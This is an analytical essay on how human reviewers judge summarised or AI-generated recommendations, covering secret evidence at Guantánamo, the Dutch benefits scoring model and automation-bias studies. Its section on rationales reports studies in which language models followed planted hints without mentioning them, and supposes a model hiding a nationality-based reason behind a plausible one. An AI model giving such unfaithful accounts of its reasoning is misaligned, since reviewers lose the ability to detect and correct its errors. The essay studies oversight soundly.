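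A duty to disclose exculpatory evidence is supposed to prevent this problem, but if officials neglect the duty, a reviewer who relies on it may do worse than one who expects no disclosure. Suppose half of all innocent people's files contain an item that would clear them, and no guilty person's file does. A reviewer thinks an allegation is 75% likely to be true, and officials disclose no such item. If officials always disclose these items, the reviewer can reasonably raise the estimate to 86%. If they never look for them, it should stay at 75%. Abraham could not get agencies to confirm that they held no exculpatory evidence, so his panels had little reason to treat the lack of disclosure as a sign that none existed.

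Krebs cites Gus Van Harten, another legal scholar, who argues that courts hearing secret evidence depend more than usual on the government to be fair and forthcoming. If an official leaves something out, that official may be the only person in the closed hearing who knows it exists.

### Mistakes that nobody discovers

The earlier example of 1,000 decisions assumed that someone knew how many were wrong. In practice, as in the Israeli cases, reviewers may find out that they overrode a detention and released a dangerous person, but they almost never find out that they approved the detention of a harmless one, because detainees can rarely prove they were harmless.

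Krebs contrasts this with a criminal trial, where a defendant can answer the charge with an alibi because the alleged act is in the past. Nobody can produce an alibi for a future act. Drawing on the legal scholar Rinat Kitai-Sangero, she therefore calls wrongful preventive detention "not merely invisible, but unknowable". Guantánamo was a mixed case. Evidence about the past could in principle disprove a tribunal's finding, but officials also worried about what a man would do if they released him.

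Learning from only one kind of mistake can make decisions worse while the record seems to improve. Suppose a reviewer considers 1,000 detainees, 510 of them dangerous and 490 harmless, and releases 200. Ten of those released commit attacks, and the 800 who stay in detention include 300 harmless people. The reviewer learns only about the ten attacks and becomes stricter. The next year, the reviewer considers another 1,000 detainees with the same mix and releases only 100, four of whom commit attacks. Visible mistakes have fallen from 10 to 4, but wrongful detentions have risen from 300 to 394, so total mistakes have risen from 310 to 398.

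The summaries may become more one-sided in the same way. After an attack, investigators are likely to reopen the attacker's file and ask why a warning did not reach the reviewer. Nobody has a similar reason to search the file of someone still in detention for omitted evidence of innocence. Officials who write summaries therefore have a stronger incentive to include incriminating details than exculpatory ones, even if none of them intends to mislead.

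### Does a "secret" label make evidence more convincing?

People may use secrecy as a rule of thumb for judging information, rating evidence more highly simply because it is secret. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy.

*how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press report that a user reposted on an internet forum, gives sample sizes and results for two of the experiments. In one, 97 Americans recruited online played the role of State Department advisers. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each of four foreign politicians and rated, from 1 to 5, whether to recommend supporting each politician. Average support was 3.01 among participants told that the favourable facts were secret and 2.53 among those told that the unfavourable ones were.

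In the other study, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real government papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president. Schneier (2013), in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, quotes the researchers' account that the papers argued different sides of whether the United States should try to stop the sale. For each student, the researchers chose one paper at random and described it as formerly classified. Students rated the NSC paper 8 out of 11 when they thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public.

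The overall averages were closer, at 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information (Richey, 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*). If these averages give both papers equal weight, the secret label barely raised the State Department paper's score, and the NSC paper accounts for nearly all of the effect. That would fit a narrower explanation, in which secrecy adds to the prestige of some institutions more than others.

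The remaining experiment is the closest to review. Participants read a real National Security Council memo from 1978 about selling fighter jets to Taiwan, and learned that the council had used it to make decisions. Those who believed the memo had been secret thought it more accurate, useful and important, and judged the council's decisions to be wiser. A reviewer who reacted this way would trust both the evidence and the decision under review more.

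The effects are modest, and the samples in the first two experiments were small. The same team ran all three experiments, so they are not independent replications. Students and online workers may also react differently from officers who read classified reports every day. The experiments make it plausible that secrecy influenced the tribunals, but they cannot show that it did. The effect could also vary with how officials withhold information. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues that disclosures by unnamed officials can increase public support for using force, because people infer that the policy is succeeding. But readers who see redactions may conclude that officials have something to hide.

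In a comment on Richey's article, someone writing as Dick Heuer questioned whether preferring secret information is a bias. He argued that to show the preference is wrong, researchers would need to show that secret information is less likely to be correct. Several of Schneier's readers made a similar point, noting that officials may write more frankly when they do not expect publication. They are right that the experiments do not show whether secret documents deserve more trust on average.

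Even a reasonable preference for secret documents helps a reviewer little when nearly all the important evidence is secret. Accurate and inaccurate reports carry the same "secret" label, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. A reviewer who trusts all of them more will override fewer wrong decisions as well as fewer correct ones. At Guantánamo, the rules already required panels to presume that the government's evidence was accurate, so any extra trust in secret documents would have made weak reports even harder to reject.

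### When a summary is good enough

The data-processing inequality does not mean that every summary loses something important. The two sides can be equal. Statisticians call a summary a sufficient statistic if it keeps everything in the evidence that bears on the question, so that

P(T | S) = P(T | E).

Someone who reads the summary should reach the same probability as someone who reads all the evidence. If a person tosses a coin 1,000 times to test whether it is biased, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, because the order of the tosses adds nothing if they were independent. In the example with the four reports, a single figure such as "3 to 5" could have been sufficient if the writer had noticed the repetition and included the exculpatory item.

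A summary can also lose information without affecting the decision. Suppose that mistaking one source for four raises the estimated probability from 75% to 99%. A reviewer will confirm a detention at either figure if the standard is "more likely than not", but the mistake changes the result if the standard is 90%.

A good summary may help a reviewer make better decisions than the full file would. The inequality concerns how much a perfect reader could learn, but real readers have limited time and attention. An Israeli judge with 20 minutes for a closed session could easily miss the one important page in a box of documents. Vivid but irrelevant details can also distract a reviewer. In two experiments, intelligence analysts adjusted their judgements less to new information about their sources' reliability when they had more sources, although the experiments also used different reliability scales.

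Summaries can preserve some information about sources in very little space. NATO's intelligence doctrine uses the Admiralty Code, which grades a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. A report marked B3 comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true. But people who assign the grades tend to match them, giving an A with a 1 or a B with a 2, so the second grade may add less than it seems to. *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) also found that analysts who rated the same combination of grades twice were less consistent when one grade was high and the other low.

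A reviewer cannot tell from a summary alone whether it is sufficient, because that depends on how it compares with the evidence. Odds of 81 to 1 would look the same whether the writer had found four independent sources or had mistaken one source for four. An assurance that the summary is complete adds little if a careless writer would give it too.

Reviewers can sometimes tell from vague or hedged wording that a summary is bad, as Abraham's panel and the judges in Parhat's case did. But a summary without such wording can still be bad, since a writer can make weak evidence look stronger by deleting the hedges.

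To find out more, the reviewer needs information that the writer of the summary did not select. It might be evidence about the case itself, like Akhdar Basit's testimony about the Uighur camp, or an inspector's findings from a random sample of the files behind such summaries. Suppose the inspector checks summaries with four matching reports and finds that 50% rest on four independent reports, 30% on one repeated source, and 20% on one repeated source with an exculpatory item omitted. The reviewer can then work out that allegations supported by such summaries are true about 79% of the time, rather than 99%.

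This corrects the reviewer's overconfidence but does not show which detentions are mistakes. If the probability of guilt is 79%, a reviewer who applies the "more likely than not" standard will still confirm the detention of all 100 people with such a summary, about 21 of them wrongly. Someone who could open every file would release the 20 people whose summaries omitted exculpatory evidence. On average, 12.5 of them would be innocent and 7.5 guilty, so the total number of mistakes, including guilty people released, would fall from about 21 to about 16.

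The sample has to be large to be reassuring. If an inspector opens 20 random files and finds no serious omissions, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 files without a serious omission, the limit falls to 3%. The inspector also has to choose the files and see everything in them. Abraham saw only what the agencies had selected, so he could not have estimated how much they left out, however many files he read.

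## How far is an AI recommendation like an intelligence summary?

Much like Abraham's panel, an official who receives an AI recommendation has a conclusion, some supporting text and little of the material behind them. An AI recommendation is a score, label or proposed decision that an AI system gives to the person who makes or confirms the decision. It may come with citations and an explanation. If the system is a language model, it may also provide a shortened record of the reasoning it wrote out before answering. The official rarely sees all the raw inputs, how much each one counted, what the system discarded or the data it learned from.

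### Why the material stays hidden

Official secrecy accounts for most of what the Guantánamo reviewers could not see. Reviewers of AI face other obstacles too, and each needs a different remedy:

| Obstacle | Example of hidden material | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Official secrecy | Classified reports and images | A security clearance |
| Trade secrecy | A company's model or training data | A contract or law that requires disclosure |
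| Volume | Thousands of hours of video | Random samples and search tools |
| Unreadable computation | The steps inside a large language model | Tests of how the output changes with the input |

The interview notes in Latif's case were secret but readable, so anyone with permission could compare them with the report. Nobody can check a large language model's recommendation against the billions of numbers inside the model in this way, even if a company publishes them all. Researchers can work out what some of the numbers represent, but they cannot yet extract a complete account of why the model gave a particular answer.

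Many systems that governments use are far simpler, and their operators could explain each recommendation if they chose to.

### The Dutch benefits model

Amnesty International calls the Dutch childcare benefits model a "black box" because its users could not see how it worked. That describes what officials saw, but the model itself could be read. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) obtained eight of its scorecards. According to the authority's 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, these listed the points for each risk indicator, such as the distance between home and childcare. The tax authorities could have shown officials which indicators had raised an application's score, but did not.

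The officials did not know the score either, according to the Dutch finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Like the British staff who review benefit advances, they could not simply defer to a score. They checked each application against the legal requirements.

Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored applications for rent benefits as well as childcare benefits before they were paid. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. If they found a mistake, they asked the applicant for documents. The ministry acknowledged that benefits were wrongly cut when applicants did not send the documents or the agency failed to record them properly.

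Amnesty and the ministry disagree about what happened to payments during a review. Amnesty writes that being selected for review immediately suspended a family's payments. The ministry says that new applicants had to wait, sometimes for months, while existing recipients kept their old payments but did not receive the increase they had requested. The ministry's account is more specific, and the tax authorities had told the data protection authority much the same before the scandal brought down the government.

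The benefits agency later studied how its staff had handled these cases, and two outside professors checked the study's design and results. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. A missing document or a small mistake could be enough for a large cut, so this figure does not show how often the model was right. Applicants filed only 3,700 formal objections, but that is weak evidence that they accepted the decisions, because according to Amnesty the authorities often refused to tell parents what they had supposedly done wrong.

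The study also compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly. In the childcare sample, officials requested documents from 448 of the 600 applicants the model had selected, and 221 did not reply fully or at all. Officials sent reminders to only 71 of those 221, and to 14 of 197 in the comparison group. The rent comparison was unsuitable, and the study did not judge whether any individual decision was correct. Still, the childcare figures suggest that the model affected who went through a harsh process more than how harsh the process was.

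This made the choice of applicants especially important, and an official reading one file could not check it. Until October 2018, the childcare model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship, but an official could not have told from a single application that this had helped get it selected for review. The pattern was visible only across many scores. People without Dutch nationality, single people and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores. The agency had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial results over the years, but the ministry admitted that it had not thought enough about the results as a whole. The data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality was discriminatory.

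The model was also trained on officials' decisions. If an official cut a benefit because the agency had lost a document, the model could learn to treat similar applications as risky. The agency added some randomly selected applications so that the training examples were not limited to cases the model had chosen. But officials judged those applications under the same strict rules, so random selection could not correct mistakes in their judgments.

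### Why a rationale is not the evidence

Language models can supply the reasons that the Dutch officials lacked, but those reasons are another output of the system. A model might recommend refusing an application because of the applicant's surname, then plausibly attribute the refusal to missing receipts. The receipts may really be missing, so checking the explanation against the file would not reveal the problem. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful because it does not reflect what produced the answer.

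Citations have a similar weakness, because they can lend authority to a conclusion that the cited passages do not support. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call this "legitimacy laundering" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They also warn that doubts can disappear when a system turns weak evidence into a polished document. The cover sheet in Parhat's case removed a doubt without any AI, by changing "said to be affiliated" to "is affiliated". The paper is a perspective piece and does not measure how often either problem occurs. A reviewer who can open the cited passages can at least check whether they support the conclusion.

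Faithfulness is harder to check because a reviewer cannot look up the true cause of an answer, so researchers introduce one themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments where the hint was a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority figure. Models followed these hints without mentioning them.

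In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the result as less than 20%, which was true of many individual tests but not of these averages. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

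Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four that Tamera Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023: cutting the reasoning short, rephrasing it, replacing it with meaningless filler, and inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, it probably did not depend on that part of the reasoning. Lanham's team found that reasoning became less faithful on most tasks as models grew. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports this correctly, but the first paper says that larger models generally did better on these tests, which shows that even specialists can misreport a result when they compress it into one sentence.

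*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down the steps. The paper also cites 2026 work showing that models can keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A reviewer therefore has more reason to trust the written steps of a difficult calculation than a paragraph explaining why an application looks suspicious.

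The hint tests do not show that the rest of the reasoning is false. But an omission can mislead a reviewer as badly as a false statement, because the missing factor might be the applicant's nationality.

AI companies have also differed in how much of this reasoning they show. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the full text and gave users a model-written summary, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning in February 2025, but with Claude 4 that May it began using a smaller model to condense long passages. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full. Someone who reads only a summary can miss part of the reasoning, and the reasoning itself may omit what drove the answer.

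### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses the term "double black box" for AI that governments use in secret. The outer box is the secrecy around national security, and the inner box is the AI system, whose workings even its users may not understand. Her Just Security article *The Double Black Box*, written ahead of her 2025 book on the subject, gives the example of the US Defense Department using computer vision (AI that interprets images) to find threatening activity and potential targets in thousands of hours of drone footage.

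An analyst who receives a flagged clip can watch it and may notice that the system has mistaken a farm tool for a weapon. But the analyst cannot watch everything the system left out, including footage that might show the same person doing ordinary farm work. A judge or member of Congress may see neither the clip nor the footage around it.

Reviewers may not know that AI was involved. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) notes that Congress may not know whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report. The judges in Parhat's case could at least see the word "reportedly" and ask who had reported it. A fluent report might give a future judge no sign that one of its claims was a model's inference. Government lawyers would also struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a private contractor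 had trained it.

The Defense Department sets out its view of human control in a 2023 directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel objects that the directive does not specify what is appropriate or who decides. It also barely covers analysts reviewing drone footage, since it concerns the use of weapons.

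Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI and require officials to report on its use, with rules partly modeled on those for covert action. Patel supports more reporting but doubts that the covert action rules are a good model. A covert operation is a distinct event that officials can report, whereas an AI system may run all day and produce a huge number of results. She asks whether members of Congress would need case studies or simulations to understand such a system, and whether they have the expertise to judge them.

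Simulations would be useful because people can test an AI system even if they cannot read its internal computation. Secrecy is most damaging when it prevents independent testers from running those simulations.

### What people can test

An operator can rerun an AI system on the same case, rerun it with one detail changed, test it on thousands of cases with known answers, and log every input and output. Nobody can do this with an informant, and no one could repeat Latif's 2001 interrogation with a different interpreter to see whether the report came out the same.

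*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a way to test a rationale by altering the input. Suppose a model recommends refusing a childcare application and gives the 60 kilometres between home and childcare as the decisive reason. A tester changes only the distance, to two kilometres. If the model still recommends refusal, the rationale was misleading. If the recommendation changes, distance mattered, but nationality may have mattered too, so the tester has to vary that separately.

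The tester should look at the scores as well as the final decisions. The director of the Dutch benefits agency told the data protection authority that lacking Dutch citizenship was never enough by itself to produce a high score. Changing only a selected applicant's citizenship might therefore have lowered the score but left it above the cut-off. A test that recorded only whether the model selected the application would then have missed the effect.

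Tests on many cases work only if someone knows the right answers. The Dutch model's examples of "correct" and "incorrect" applications came largely from officials' own decisions, so a model that matched those decisions perfectly would have repeated all their mistakes. In preventive detention, where wrongful detentions stay hidden, even a perfectly repeatable system would be hard to test.

### One mistake, many cases

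A fault in a model can affect every similar case, whereas an informant's lie about one man may harm only him. Suppose a model wrongly flags any application that uses a childcare centre's old name, and 1,000 of 50,000 honest applicants do this. If 50 officials each review 20 of these applications, each may treat them as a few odd cases, and nobody sees all 1,000.

The same fault can also affect the same person repeatedly. Suppose five agencies each wrongly reject 5% of honest applicants. If their mistakes were independent, all five would reject the same honest applicant about once in 3.2 million cases. If all five used one model that made the same mistakes each time, this would happen once in 20 cases. Human officials can share mistakes too, for example by following the same bad instruction, but a shared model can spread a mistake further and faster.

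Asking several copies of a model does little to solve this. If the copies always give the same answer, a reviewer who treats each answer as separate evidence is counting the same evidence more than once. Repeated runs are useful mainly when they disagree, because that shows the answer is unstable. Models from different companies may give more independent answers, but they can still share errors if they learned from similar data.

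Repetition makes a fault easier to correct once someone finds it. With a complete log, an operator could search for every application that named a centre's old name, rerun the corrected model and identify the people it had wrongly flagged. The Dutch authorities could not do this. They had no documentation of the model's training before March 2016, so the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not verify the tax authorities' statement that the model had used citizenship since 2013. The 2024 study did not assess who had been wrongly selected, because an earlier analysis had concluded that the selections could not be reconstructed.

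## How often do people catch wrong AI recommendations?

A complete log lets an operator trace a fault after it has done damage. Until then, most institutions rely on each case's reviewer to notice errors. Reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available information contradicts it.

Researchers can measure how often people catch wrong recommendations only if they know which ones are wrong, so they plant errors or use old cases with known outcomes. In three experiments on breast screening, specialists resisted between a fifth and two-thirds of the AI's wrong suggestions. Most studies in other fields use less direct measures.

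### Breast screening

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme to examine 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they examined the same mammograms with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was wrong on 28, missing 14 cancers and raising 14 false alarms. The median reader found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when reading without it, but 39% when reading with it.

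By contrast, readers did better with the AI on its false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of these healthy women compared with 21% on their own. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the journal version, shows one example in which the AI's highest score was only 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious in that image without AI, but only two did with it. The low score may have reassured them even though the AI had flagged the case.

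Every reader did the round without AI first, so another possible explanation is that readers became less willing to recall anyone the second time. That would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, whatever the AI showed them. A group that read the images twice without AI would have shown whether this happened.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which a team in Milan had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and deliberately shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on the scale used to grade suspicion. When the radiologists saw a wrong rating before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they saw it after a first reading, they changed their answer to match it in 61 of 180 (34%). Filippo Pesapane, who led the study, advises radiologists in *What should we teach radiology residents now that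 the algorithm reads too?* to form their own reading before looking at the AI's, and calls this the least demanding protection available. His experiment suggests that it protects them only slightly, although the two percentages measure somewhat different behaviour.

Both studies follow a 2023 experiment with much more alarming results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI system had rated the images, but the researchers had written the ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

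| Experiment | Wrong advice | Reader resisted or corrected it | Readers without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 10 readers | AI missed a cancer | 39% | 71% |
| Britain, 10 readers | AI raised a false alarm | 39% | 21% |
| Milan, 6 radiologists | Rating shown before the reader decided | 64% | – |
| Milan, 6 radiologists | Rating shown after a first reading | 66% | – |
| 2023, least experienced | Wrong rating | 20% | Not tested |
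| 2023, moderately experienced | Wrong rating | 25% | Not tested |
| 2023, most experienced | Wrong rating | 46% | Not tested |

The 2023 experiment had no group reading without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. Correct suggestions probably raised the 80% figure, just as wrong ones lowered the 20% figure, so the 60-point gap overstates the harm from wrong advice. In all three experiments, the AI was also wrong far more often than a working system would be. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the 2023 figures cannot simply be applied to practice, and the Milan team says much the same about its own results.

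In a Swedish trial of ordinary screening, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include many that the readers missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates showed that AI support was no worse than the usual method, which was what the trial was designed to test. Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, according to epocrates, so the AI did not cause more false alarms.

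The trial and the experiments are compatible. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and the AI misses 100 of them. If the British result held exactly, readers would find 39 of those 100 instead of 71, a loss of 32. But if the AI's marks helped readers find 4 more of every 100 cancers among the other 900, they would gain 36. Readers would then find four more cancers overall, despite being much worse at catching the AI's errors.

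### Hiring, lending and identifying aircraft

The European Commission's research centre studied whether human reviewers would correct an AI system that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 members of the public first did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were each shown 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair, either to hire for the sums or to lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose did well.

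One group of professionals decided alone. A second had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third had a "generic" system that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems about equally, but only slightly. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. But a small influence on every choice can change the overall pattern. Professionals without AI favoured women, while those with the generic system disadvantaged both women and Italians. The fair system removed the bias against men but not the bias by nationality.

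The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasizes that people were just as likely to follow either system, but this does not mean that they obeyed both. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, because most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. This comparison may overstate the AI's advantage because the researchers trained it on the same 528 people and did not test it on new ones.

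The experiment doesn't give a catch rate because the AI's preference for a man over a woman might be correct in one pair and wrong in another, and the bias appears only across many choices. The professionals faced the same difficulty as the Dutch benefits officials, who could not see from a single file how the model treated nationality. The professionals learned from the warning what was wrong with the system, but not which recommendations the fault had affected.

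*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

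The public probably followed about 18% of the wrong advice, so these figures do not mean that people caught more than 90% of the errors. The public's percentage is a share of 1,592 trials, which is close to the number of easier rounds in which the design would have produced any AI advice, right or wrong, and only half of that advice was wrong. People who had already given the wrong answer and saw the AI agree also missed the error, but the 18% excludes them because they had no reason to switch.

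Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is at least as likely an explanation. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. Members of the public identified only 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice from any source.

### How software developers oversee AI agents

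*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used software agents, AI systems that plan and write code on their own. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Unlike the officers at Guantánamo, the developers had access to everything they had to approve. But the agents produced code faster than the developers could read it, and the developers understood it less well than code they had written themselves.

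Users of the coding agent did much of their oversight before it started. They listed things it must never delete, worked out a plan with it, and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. If they asked it to fix something afterwards, they had to review the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts too.

Many developers therefore took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some relied on test results instead of reading the code, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Developers working with unfamiliar tools tended to trust the agent because they could not judge its work. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and told the interviewer, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works". Another gave the same task to two agents and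 felt more confident when they agreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is fair because nobody can closely read an unlimited amount of code. The shortcuts can still miss errors. A plan doesn't show where the agent later departed from it. Tests find only the faults that their author thought of, and sometimes the agent writes the tests. Two agents may agree because they made the same mistake.

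The interviews cannot show how many errors got through, because nobody counted them. They do show that access to the evidence is not enough if reviewers lack the time or knowledge to use it. How closely developers checked the agents' work also varied with the stakes. One developer approved every line of code for larger systems, while others let agents run almost freely on prototypes. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and reviewing the result of a long task is probably harder.

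### How widespread is automation bias?

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven were in healthcare, and others covered areas such as finance, defence and public administration. The review identifies trust in the system and the difficulty of the task as the main causes of automation bias, and professional experience as one of the best protections. But Romeo and Conti searched for papers that used terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance". This search would be less likely to find studies that looked for something else and found that people ignored the AI, so the review cannot show how common the bias is.

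Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype. They were more inclined to dismiss low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than teachers with Dutch names and similar scores. Such reviewers override some recommendations, so their override rate suggests effective checking, but their overrides depend on their prejudices rather than on whether the advice is wrong.

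The type of participant also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which used experts doing tasks like their own work. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that these workers had little reason to check the advice carefully. This is plausible, but the readers in the British and Milan experiments were specialists doing a familiar task, and they still followed a good deal of wrong advice.

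Some studies do not separate correct AI recommendations from wrong ones. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. An agreement rate, like an override rate, cannot show how many errors people caught.

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault made their risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they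 could notice when a score did not fit that information.

### When people should leave the machine alone

Reviewers who catch some errors can still make decisions worse overall if they override too many correct recommendations. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better.

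A trial of 50 physicians, published the same year, fits this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, while those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access to the model made little use of its good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

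Later results are more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which a language model modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care, and other work suggesting larger gains when physicians also receive AI training. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language model suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

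Psychologists studied the same problem long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. When William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons in 2000, formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of them, and clinicians in no more than about a sixth. In a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov, a formula for detecting brain damage from intelligence tests was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and in 75% when they also saw the formula's result, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

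Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but a friend knows he has just broken his leg. The friend should ignore the formula, because it doesn't take the broken leg into account.

Few clues are as strong as a broken leg. When a system is right nine times out of ten, a clue has to meet the same nine-to-one standard that applies to overrides in general. A caller's statement that a child has moved to another address might meet it, but a bad feeling about a job applicant probably would not.

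This helps explain the Commission's results. The researchers limited the AI to the same facts about each applicant that the professionals saw, so the professionals had no extra information to justify an override. Afterwards, they told the researchers that people were better at judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities. That may be true in a real interview, but the experiment gave them no chance to show it.

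In 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in which American judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When judges overrode it, 90% of them were less accurate than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate than the algorithm, which an average over all the judges would have hidden. The more accurate judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

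### Why reviewers miss errors

A low catch rate can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another:

| Cause | What might help |
|---|---|
| The reviewer lacks information | Access to evidence that the system did not use |
| The reviewer trusts the system too much | Feedback on when the system is wrong |
| The reviewer has too little time | Fewer cases, or easier ways to check them |
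| The reviewer lacks skill | Training, or more experienced reviewers |
| The reviewer is punished for disagreeing | Protection and real authority |

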